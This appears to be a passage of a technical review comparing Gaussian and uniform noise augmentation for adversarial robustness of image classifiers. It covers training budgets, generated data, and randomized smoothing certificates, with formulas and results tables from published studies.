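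On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, accuracy under the same attack was 0.08% for FGSM training, 16.49% for RS-FGSM and 17.12% for N-FGSM. The weaker noise in RS-FGSM was enough to prevent the collapse, and the stronger noise in N-FGSM added less than one percentage point.

At ε = 8/255, the noise in N-FGSM has a typical length of 2.0, slightly more than the attack step's 1.7. But if the network's score is linear near the image and its weights are spread over all the pixels, the attack step changes the score roughly 40 times as much as typical noise does, and so accounts for nearly all of the movement towards the decision boundary.

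De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps the loss smooth enough for one gradient step to be a useful attack. In collapsed networks, the loss has a sharp peak along the FGSM direction, and gradients at nearby points no longer align. Their plots of N-FGSM networks show no such distortion. This fits Bishop's result that noise penalises sharp changes in the output. However, the plots alone do not prove that smoothing is the cause.

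Training networks on the noise without the attack step lowered clean accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations of a similar size did, but gave no significant robustness against larger attacks.

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign, an earlier method that prevents the collapse with an explicit penalty, while using a third of the compute. Training with ten-step PGD still gave higher robust accuracy, by a margin that grew with ε, but each of its attacks took ten times as much compute as N-FGSM's.

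### Results by noise and attack

The percentages below are accuracies under attack unless labeled otherwise in the table. The trials use different datasets, networks and attacks, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Trial | Noise and scale | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues, CIFAR-10 pairs | Cube, a = 0.1 to 1.0 | One gradient direction, L2 length up to 5 | Attack flipped 90–94% of correctly classified images, against 90% without noise |
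| Sutton and colleagues, CIFAR-10 pairs | Euclidean ball, b = 3.2 to 32 | One gradient direction, L2 length up to 5 | Attack flipped 91–96%, against 90% without noise |
| Cheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | PGD, 100 steps, L-infinity 0.03 | 9.5%, against 0.1% with no defence and 36.3% with adversarial training |
| Avrutskiy, pictures of cubes | Gaussian, σ = 0.005 to 0.17 | Worst very small L2 change | Lowest overall vulnerability at σ = 0.095 |
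| *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Fashion-MNIST | Structured Gaussian noise in the second layer | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 57%, against 74% with adversarial training |
| de Jorge and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Uniform, k = 8/255, then an attack step of 10/255 | PGD, 50 steps and ten restarts, L-infinity 8/255 | 49.7%, but 0% with an attack step of 12/255 |

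## Trials with a fixed number of training images

Making ten noisy copies of each image also enlarges the training set and lengthens training, so any gain in robustness may come from the noise, the larger set or the longer training. In the only CIFAR-10 trial that kept set size and training time equal, replacing each image with a single noisy copy raised accuracy against transferred attacks by 27 percentage points. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with white-box attacks or with uniform noise.

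### Three budgets

A fair comparison has to control three budgets: original images, stored rows and training updates, of which there is one for each batch.

With batches of 128, one pass through 50,000 images takes about 390 updates, and one pass through ten copies of each takes about 3,900. The table shows how several training plans would use each budget:

| Training plan | Original images | Stored rows | Passes | Updates |
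|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 39,000 |
| Ten noisy copies of each | 50,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 391,000 |
| Ten exact copies of each | 50,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 391,000 |
| Ten noisy copies, shorter training | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 | 39,000 |
| One noisy copy of each, no originals | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 39,000 |
| Ten noisy copies of a tenth of the images | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 39,000 |
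| Ten times as many different images | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 391,000 |

The first two plans differ in noise, number of rows and number of updates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of noise. Ten exact copies of each image are the right control for ten noisy copies, because only the noise differs. Training on the exact copies for 100 passes is practically the same as training on the originals for 1,000. Replacing each image with one noisy copy keeps all three budgets the same as in clean training. The last two plans test whether noise can substitute for new images.

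Chernyak and colleagues got better results when they increased the stored copies of each image from one to ten, but this also gave them 5.5 times as many training rows and probably a similar increase in updates. A control trained on exact copies would be especially useful there.

The number of updates can greatly raise or lower robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues trained networks with N-FGSM, which combines noise with one attack step. The networks' final accuracy under PGD was 48.1% on a short schedule but 36.6% on a much longer one. The best checkpoint on the longer schedule reached 48.5%, so the extra training had caused overfitting.

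In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a large residual network on ImageNet. Increasing training from 100 to 200 passes over the same images raised its robust accuracy from 40.0% to 44.4%. Adding 5 million computer-generated images at 100 passes raised it only to 42.3%.

### One altered copy of each image

In *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept the number of training images, passes and updates the same in every trial. They were competing in a contest that let entrants design the training data but not the network or the loss. For each trial, they altered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by one method and trained for 185 passes, or about 72,000 updates.

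The Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.005, a standard deviation of 0.071 and a typical L2 norm of 3.9. Salt-and-pepper noise turned 40% of pixels black or white. For the adversarial sets, Liu and colleagues trained a network on clean images, then attacked it with FGSM or PGD at L-infinity limits of 8, 12 and 16 colour steps. They stored the attacked images and did not update them as the new network learned, so this was not adversarial training in the usual sense. Making these sets took extra compute before training began.

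The contest's test set contained clean images, images with 18 kinds of damage, and adversarial images computed against a group of other networks. Each cell gives accuracy first for PreActResNet-18, a residual network, and then for a wide residual network. The score is the average of all six accuracies.

| Training images | Clean | Damaged | Adversarial | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% / 99.2% | 63.5% / 61.1% | 37.2% / 38.0% | 66.4% |
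| Gaussian noise | 93.9% / 93.5% | 69.7% / 69.8% | 64.3% / 65.1% | 76.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 96.4% / 97.5% | 71.6% / 72.7% | 54.1% / 53.3% | 74.3% |
| FGSM, 8 steps of colour | 38.9% / 45.2% | 23.5% / 31.2% | 27.6% / 34.6% | 33.5% |
| FGSM, 12 | 29.9% / 27.7% | 19.8% / 21.4% | 21.5% / 23.9% | 24.0% |
| FGSM, 16 | 18.7% / 23.9% | 14.2% / 16.4% | 15.9% / 19.8% | 18.1% |
| PGD, 8 | 73.0% / 87.8% | 44.1% / 59.9% | 78.6% / 80.5% | 70.6% |
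| PGD, 12 | 61.2% / 75.2% | 41.8% / 49.6% | 75.0% / 77.5% | 63.4% |
| PGD, 16 | 45.8% / 59.1% | 38.2% / 43.2% | 69.2% / 72.1% | 54.6% |

Gaussian noise raised accuracy on adversarial images by 27 points for both networks and lowered clean accuracy by five to six points. The number of training images and updates stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. Training on PGD images gave the highest accuracy on adversarial images but did much more harm elsewhere, and Gaussian noise had the best overall score.

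These figures differ from robust accuracy in the usual sense because the attacks were made without access to the network under test. In five of the six PGD results, the network did better on adversarial images than on clean ones, which could not happen if an attack on the network itself had started from the same clean images. This may be because the training perturbations all push an image away from its true class, as judged by one fixed network, so the pattern of the perturbation is a clue to the label. A network that learned to use this clue would do well on similar perturbations and badly without them. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the poor FGSM results to the attack's single large step, which they think destroys too much of the clean image.

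The clean accuracy of 99.2% is also higher than the roughly 93% to 96% that residual networks of this size usually get on the full CIFAR-10 test set, so the contest's clean images were probably easier than average.

Liu and colleagues then tried ten mixtures, again with 50,000 images each. Every mixture had 10,000 images with Gaussian noise and 10,000 with salt-and-pepper noise. The other 30,000 were as follows:

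| Mixture | The other 30,000 images |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | FGSM at 8, 12 or 16 |
| 4, 5, 6 | PGD at 8, 12 or 16 |
| 7 | 10,000 each of FGSM at 8, 12 and 16 |
| 8 | 10,000 each of clean, FGSM at 8 and FGSM at 12 |
| 9 | 10,000 each of PGD at 8, 12 and 16 |
| 10 | 10,000 each of clean, PGD at 8 and PGD at 12 |

Mixture 4 scored best. The mixtures with PGD images all did fairly well, and the method placed eighth among 3,691 teams. Every mixture had the same amount of Gaussian noise, so these results can't show how much the noise contributed. Periodically resetting the learning rate to its maximum also added two to three points.

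Liu and colleagues did not try uniform noise, so the trial says nothing about which distribution is better.

### How many of the images to alter

Liu and colleagues altered every image in their single-method sets. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of altered images. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 to 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. They kept the number of images and training passes the same and averaged ten runs for each setting.

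Accuracy on test images with the same noise rose sharply when 5% of the training images were noisy and levelled off at about 10%, or 4,500 images. Clean accuracy stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 whatever the share of noisy images, but fell as the share grew at σ = 0.3 and 0.5. Salt-and-pepper noise followed the same pattern. At its strongest setting, accuracy on noisy test images rose from about 25% with no noisy training images to about 91% when 10% to 20% of the training images were noisy. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, even when all the training images were noisy.

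The trial measured tolerance of noise and blur and included no attacks. A share of noisy images that is enough for that tolerance may be far too small for resisting attacks. A network that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would score almost perfectly on this test, even though its nearest errors could be very close to the clean images. Moving the decision boundary farther from those images means removing much rarer errors, and a training set with few noisy images contains few examples of them.

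In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) attacked networks trained with different shares of altered images, but they did not use additive noise. They tested five newer methods: MixUp, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), CutOut (which blanks out a patch), a version of MixUp that blends a network's internal activations, and images generated by a diffusion model. They also tested a classical mixture of rotations, flips and colour changes. For each method, they altered between 10% and 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained three ResNet-18 networks per setting. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using small perturbation limits of 0.1 in the L2 norm and 1/255 in the L-infinity norm.

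The share of training images altered had a large effect on robustness. Used alone, both kinds of MixUp and CutMix made networks easier to attack than no augmentation did, and increasingly so as the share rose. Classical augmentation improved robustness considerably, and its effect depended less on the share. Earlier papers that credited the newer methods with gains in robustness had always combined them with classical augmentation and usually tested only one share.

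The share of noisy images may also affect how well noise augmentation works. In Chernyak and colleagues' trial of fresh Gaussian noise, including clean images alongside the noisy ones raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3% to 26%, although it also doubled the number of images per pass. A trial that tests only one share could therefore make noise augmentation look much better or worse than it would at another.

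### What a copy is worth in new images

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, worked out an exchange rate between augmented and real images. They trained networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted a smooth curve of accuracy against the number of original images. Let f_ref be the curve without augmentation and f_aug the curve with it. At n original images, the augmentation is worth

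$$v(n)=f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(n)\big)-n$$

extra images. In words, one finds how many plain images would give the same accuracy and subtracts the number already there.

TrivialAug, which applies a randomly chosen change of colour or shape along with flips and crops, helped a network trained on 50,000 images about as much as 100,000 extra images would have. This benefit shrank quickly as the dataset grew, because many of the altered images look unlike real ones. Horizontal flips helped less than TrivialAug on small datasets but continued to help up to 350,000 images.

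Geiping and colleagues also trained on fixed numbers of stored copies. Replacing each image with one TrivialAug version lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. Storing two or four versions of each image gave large gains, and a few versions gave most of the benefit of drawing new ones throughout training. On CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark of damaged images, even one altered version improved accuracy more than almost any number of additional clean images.

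They did not test additive noise or attacks. Applying the formula to robust accuracy would also be a problem, because ordinary training leaves robust accuracy near zero, and more clean images might never raise it to the level reached by training with noise. The exchange rate would then be infinite, even for a very weak defence. Adversarial training on different numbers of images would give a more informative reference curve.

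For noise, adding images to the training set may not be necessary. Alfadly and colleagues tested a penalty that approximates the effect of Gaussian noise without generating any. They compared it with using noisy copies to enlarge training sets to 6, 11 or 21 times their original size. Because the copies tended to improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy, they compared only networks with similar clean accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, a small network trained with the penalty did as well as or better than one trained on the 21-fold set. They aimed for tolerance of Gaussian noise, so this does not show that the penalty protects against attacks.

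### Why robustness needs more examples

New examples contain information that noisy copies of existing ones lack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved a result of this kind for a simple model of the data. In the model, two classes have average images θ and −θ, where each of the d coordinates of θ is about 1 in size. Individual images vary around their class average with standard deviation s in every coordinate, and s is proportional to the fourth root of d.

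In this model, one example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy takes many more. A short calculation shows why. Take n examples, reverse the sign of those from the second class, and use their average as the weights of a linear classifier:

$$\mathbf{w}=\theta+\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **g** is a vector of standard normal errors from the natural scatter of the examples. A typical image scores about d. An attack that changes every coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. While the errors dominate the weights, this drop is about 0.8εsd/√n. The attack therefore fails only when n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²s², which is proportional to ε²√d.

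Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d, no learning algorithm does noticeably better under attack than guessing. So for a fixed ε, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and the logarithm. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55.

Noisy copies of the training examples cannot reduce the errors in **w**. Averaging many noisy copies of an example cancels the added noise and leaves the original example, including its natural scatter. The lower bound also applies to any method that uses the n examples, including one that first makes noisy copies of them.

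This result concerns one artificial distribution and does not establish how many photographs a robust network needs. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap on real images. An adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its clean test accuracy was 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

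MNIST is an exception, possibly because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. In a second theoretical model, where each coordinate is −1 or 1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first applies a threshold to each coordinate does not. Adding a threshold to the network also greatly reduced the number of MNIST training images it needed. A good result with few MNIST images is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on photographs.

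### Generated images

Gowal and colleagues tested whether a generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images could produce useful new ones. They made a million images with each of several generators, labeled them with an ordinary classifier where necessary, and mixed them with the originals during adversarial training. They kept the same network and the same number of updates, about 19,000 with batches of 1,024.

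The researchers suspected that common augmentations add little to adversarial training because the altered images are too close to their originals. To test this, they took 10,000 images of each kind and found each image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other images of the same kind. They measured the distance between images using the internal features of an image-recognition network. Ideally, each of the three groups would supply a third of the neighbours. They measured robust accuracy against AutoAttack and an additional targeted attack, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255.

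| Extra images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to their own kind | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.4% |
| MixUp | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | – |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.7% |

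The diffusion images came closest to the ideal and raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points with no extra updates. The MixUp images stayed close to the training set. So did images altered by CutOut, CutMix and two automatic augmentation methods, whose nearest neighbours were training images in 60% to 67% of cases. Gowal and colleagues did not include noisy copies, but a copy with small noise has the same content as its original, so it should also stay close to the training set.

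The "Gaussian fitted to each class" is different from Gaussian noise. Gowal and colleagues calculated how pixels vary together across the 5,000 training images of a class, then drew new, very blurry images from a normal distribution with that pattern. Even these images added about a point when they made up a fifth of each batch. Random draws can evidently help adversarial training if they follow the variation between images, which independent noise on each pixel does not.

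Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound limits what any method can learn from a given number of examples. The diffusion model was trained on only the original 50,000 images, so its success is consistent with the bound and shows that adversarial training alone had not yet reached that limit on CIFAR-10. Noisy copies could in principle also help a network make better use of its examples, but there is no comparable result for them.

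Some of the later gains again came from increasing both the number of images and the amount of training. Gowal and colleagues raised the same network's robust accuracy to 63.4% with 100 million diffusion images, but they also trained it for five times as many passes. Bartoldson and colleagues, who reached about 74% with a much larger network, fitted curves of robust accuracy against the amount of generated data in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They showed the network each image only once to measure the value of a unique image, but at a fixed batch size each additional image also adds training.

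The curves level off at about 90%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), this is partly because some attacked images no longer look like their original class, even to people. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) reported 67.3% under AutoAttack for the architecture that Gowal and colleagues had used, and 67.9% when training also used the diffusion model's internal features. All these results come from adversarial training, which is already a strong defence, so they do not show what new images would add to training on random noise.

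### Uniform and Gaussian noise on equal terms

No published trial seems to use a strong attack to compare networks trained only on uniform noise with networks trained only on Gaussian noise, with the same number of training rows, number of updates and noise variance. Sutton and colleagues came close when they compared cube noise with ball noise of the same length, but they didn't test Gaussian noise, and their attack searched along only one direction.

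De Jorge and colleagues matched everything, including the variance, but always added an FGSM step to the noise. They trained on CIFAR-10 with the same schedule for both distributions and tested with 50-step PGD, ten restarts and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. For each uniform half-width k, the Gaussian noise had the same standard deviation:

| Half-width k | Attack step in training | Uniform | Gaussian |
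|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6/255 | 44.14 ± 0.24% | 44.23 ± 0.17% |
| 4/255 | 8/255 | 47.93 ± 0.11% | 47.98 ± 0.14% |
| 4/255 | 10/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 6/255 | 44.44 ± 0.13% | 44.41 ± 0.04% |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 48.16 ± 0.21% | 48.21 ± 0.11% |
| 8/255 | 10/255 | 49.68 ± 0.25% | 49.83 ± 0.10% |
| 16/255 | 6/255 | 44.44 ± 0.15% | 44.59 ± 0.22% |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 48.12 ± 0.07% | 48.34 ± 0.10% |
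| 16/255 | 10/255 | 49.77 ± 0.37% | 49.77 ± 0.23% |

The two distributions never differed by more than 0.22 points, and training collapsed at the same setting for both. Clean accuracy was also within 0.25 points wherever training did not collapse. These results match the theory for matched variances and are good evidence that the shape of the noise hardly matters when noise accompanies an attack step. They are weaker evidence about noise alone, since the attack step causes most of the boundary's movement. De Jorge and colleagues also trained on noise without the attack step, which helped against small attacks, but they tried only uniform noise.

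A noise-only comparison would probably need many more networks. The standard deviations in the table are all below 0.4 points, so a few runs per setting are enough to detect a difference of about one point. But Chernyak and colleagues' five CIFAR-10 networks with ten stored copies had a standard deviation of 11 points under PGD. If Gaussian networks varied as much, a trial with five networks of each kind could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points.

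## Guarantees for classifiers trained on noise

The trials so far attacked a network and counted its errors, so their results depend on how good the attacks were. Randomized smoothing provides a provable guarantee, but it needs noise at test time as well as in training. It classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted class. Gaussian noise guarantees robustness to much larger L2 perturbations than cube noise does, but cube noise often does better against L1 attacks.

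### From votes to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Train a base network on images with fresh Gaussian noise and their original labels.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of a test image, using the same σ, and note which class the network returns most often.
3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network puts in that class.
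4. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true vote share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return the class and a certified radius that depends only on p and σ. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound on the vote share is then 89.7%. With σ = 0.25, the certified L2 radius is 0.316, so no shorter perturbation can change the result of the vote. The certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky random draws.

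The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies of an image, not to a single pass through the network. The network may misclassify an image very close to the original, as long as it classifies most noisy copies of that nearby image correctly. A network that trains on noise and then classifies each image once, like those in the earlier trials, has no certificate. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) also attributes certification to smoothing rather than to noise augmentation. Training on noise matters because it raises the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly.

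Voting over many noisy copies makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies per image, prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

### The Gaussian radius

If the winning class has a vote share of at least p, the certified L2 radius is

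$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

An attack δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The proof asks which classifier, out of all those with vote share p at the original image, would lose the most votes from that move. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its vote share after the attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. Every other classifier keeps at least as many votes.

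This is the flat-boundary formula with an error rate of 1 − p. It guarantees that the vote stays the same within a distance R, whatever the shape of the boundary. The earlier use of the formula only estimated the distance to the network's own boundary, and could be badly wrong if that boundary curved. For a linear classifier, the vote always agrees with the classifier itself and R is the exact margin. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger L2 radius can be guaranteed from the vote share alone.

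*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the same result as a limit on slope. For any base network, Φ⁻¹(vote share) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. More noise therefore makes the vote change more slowly but also makes the images harder to classify.

### The cube radius

For cube noise, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, give the certified L1 radius as

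$$R_1=2a\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

A short argument confirms it. An attack δ shifts the cube of possible noisy images, and the old and new cubes overlap in a box. The share of the old cube that lies outside this box is

$$1-\prod_i\left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2a}\right)\ \le\ \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_1}{2a}$$

At worst, the classifier assigned every copy in the part no longer covered to the winning class, and assigns every copy in the newly covered part to other classes. The winning class still has more than half the votes if the L1 norm of δ is below R₁. An attack that changes a single pixel value can reach this limit.

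### An example at matched variance

With σ = 0.25, the matching cube has half-width a = 0.433. The table gives certified radii for a CIFAR-10 image when the winning class has a true vote share of 90% or 99.9%:

| Norm of the attack | Gaussian, 90% | Cube, 90% | Gaussian, 99.9% | Cube, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.320 | 0.346 | 0.773 | 0.432 |
| L2 | 0.320 | 0.0080 | 0.773 | 0.0108 |
| L-infinity | 0.0058 | 0.00014 | 0.0139 | 0.00019 |

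The Gaussian radius is the same for L1 and L2 because the worst L2 attack of a given length could lie along a single coordinate, where the two norms agree. The L-infinity radius is smaller by a factor of √d, or about 55 for d = 3,072. The L2 and L-infinity entries for the cube come from the overlap formula, with the attack spread evenly over all 3,072 values.

For L1 attacks, cube noise gives the larger radius when the vote share is below about 93.3%, and Gaussian noise when it is higher. The cube's L1 radius can never exceed a, because shifting the cube by a along one coordinate moves half of it outside its old position. The Gaussian radius has no limit in theory, but in practice, even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

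For L2 attacks, the guaranteed radius under Gaussian noise is 40 times the radius under cube noise at a 90% vote share and 72 times at 99.9%. At matched variance, the two kinds of noise affect most image classifiers almost identically, so this gap does not mean that an actual network is that much weaker under cube noise. The guarantee is smaller for cube noise because it must hold for every possible classifier, including one whose answer depends on whether a pixel has crossed the cube's sharp edge, which Gaussian noise lacks.

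### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network, using the same Gaussian noise in training and in the vote:

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
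| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Larger noise allows larger radii to be certified but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The zeros in the first two rows appear because the radius exceeds the 3.8σ limit. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at r = 0.5 was 49%, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images.

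Yang and colleagues compared noise distributions over the same range of variances, again with matching noise in training and in the vote. For each L1 radius, they reported the best certified accuracy at any variance:

| L1 radius | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, cube | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 48% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 59% | 40% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 43% | 26% | 42% |
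| 4.0 | 3% | 18% | 14% | 25% |

Cube noise also did significantly better than Gaussian noise against L1 attacks. This is compatible with the Gaussian's lead at a vote share of 99.9%, because the trainer can choose the noise level to suit the radius, and cube noise has the advantage when the noise is large and the majority is modest. To certify an L1 radius of σ/2, for example, cube noise needs a vote share of 64% and Gaussian noise needs 69%.

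Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory of optimal noise shapes. When the winning class has barely more than half the votes, the best noise for L1 attacks has cube-shaped contours, and the best for L2 attacks has spherical ones. In their L2 experiments, other spherical distributions, including Euclidean ball noise, performed nearly as well as Gaussian noise. These experiments changed the training noise and the voting noise together, so they do not isolate the effect of the training noise.

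### Why the base network needs noise in training

The certificate is valid however the base network was trained, but it is usually useless if the network was trained without noise. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) applied smoothing to a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed network had zero accuracy on at least eight of the ten classes. When the network was trained with noise of the same size, its accuracy on the worst class was 55%.

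*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared Gaussian smoothing with and without noise in training at several noise levels. Certified accuracy was much lower without the training noise on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The reason is that noisy images in high dimensions lie far from clean ones, so a network that has trained only on clean images has had no practice with anything similar. Cohen and colleagues also give a more formal argument for noise augmentation. Let q(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Because the logarithm is concave,

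$$\log \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[q(x+\delta)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\log q(x+\delta)\big]$$

The right side is the negative of the noise-augmented cross-entropy loss. The left side is the logarithm of a softened vote share, in which each copy contributes a probability instead of a whole vote. Lowering the training loss therefore raises a lower bound on the log of the softened vote share. Noise augmentation has a much more direct purpose here than when the trainer hopes it will widen the network's own margin.

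Other training methods can improve on noise augmentation alone. Yang and colleagues added stability training, which also discourages the network's output from changing under noise, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L1 radius of 4 from 25% to 39%.

Training and voting can use different noise levels. Cohen and colleagues fixed the voting noise at σ = 0.5 and trained networks at several noise levels. Certified accuracy was highest when the two levels matched, and it fell more when the training noise was too low than when it was too high. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, tested more closely spaced levels and found that the best training noise often differed from the voting noise. The two results do not contradict each other, because Pal and Sulam measured only the vote's accuracy on clean images, not certified accuracy.

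### When noise in training helps the vote

Pal and Sulam proved that, without further assumptions about the data, training on noise does not necessarily help the smoothed classifier. Their theory covers two classes and assumes that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it receives. Training on clean data gives a classifier that returns class 1 wherever h(x), the probability that input x belongs to class 1, is above one half. Training on noisy data gives a classifier that applies the same threshold to the average of h over the noise.

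The result depends on what Pal and Sulam call the interference distance, the distance between separate regions of class 1. If these regions are balls and lie farther apart than the noise can reach, noise in training can only do harm. At the edge of a ball, more than half of the noise lands outside, so averaging over the noise shrinks the region, first in training and again in the vote. Pal and Sulam also proved an upper bound on the added error for regions of any shape, and it rises with both the training noise and the voting noise.

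If the regions are close together, noise in training can fill the gap between them. For example, suppose that inputs are spread evenly along a line, and that class 1 occupies the intervals from −5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 5. Everything else is class 0, including the gap of width 1 in the middle.

Suppose the vote uses uniform noise with a half-width of 9.5, which covers a length of 19. Class 1 has a total length of 9, so it never gets more than 47% of the votes. The vote therefore returns class 0 everywhere and misclassifies all of class 1. If the classifier is first trained on uniform noise with a half-width of 1.5, two thirds of the noise added at the middle of the gap lands in class 1, so the trained classifier returns class 1 everywhere from −5 to 5. This region has a length of 10, which is enough for class 1 to win the vote throughout it. The only remaining errors are in the gap, so the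 total length of misclassified inputs falls from 9 to 1.

If the gap were 2 wide, the same training noise would not fill it. At the centre, only a third of the noise would land in class 1, and the vote would still misclassify all of class 1.

Pal and Sulam tested the theory on artificial data in a square with sides of length 100. They placed discs of radius 10 at random, with a minimum distance between them, and labelled the discs class 1. With a minimum distance of 3, training noise did not help at any level they tried. With smaller distances, training noise began to help as the voting noise increased.

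They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise between σ = 0 and σ = 1, and smoothed each one at a range of levels. Some noise in training always reduced the vote's error on clean test images. They take this as a sign that real images have small interference distances, but they had no efficient way to measure those distances.

There is a simpler explanation. In the theory, a classifier trained on clean data labels every input correctly, even very noisy ones. A real network trained on clean images does not, as the collapse in the tests by Mohapatra and colleagues shows, so training with noise would help it whatever the distance between its class regions.

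The theory is also limited to accuracy on clean inputs, which is only an upper bound on certified accuracy. It treats the average of h over the noise as the best classifier for noisy data, but this is exact only if all inputs within reach of the noise are equally common. Otherwise, the average should give more weight to common inputs. The example on a line meets this condition, but natural images do not.

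### What smoothing costs in accuracy

Smoothing lowers accuracy unevenly. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and recorded the accuracy of each class:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
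| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column counts the radius of a misclassified image as zero. More noise keeps increasing the radius for correctly classified images, but it also causes more errors, so the mean over all images peaks near σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, one smoothed network classified 68% of ships correctly but only 22% of cats, a gap that a single certified accuracy figure doesn't show.

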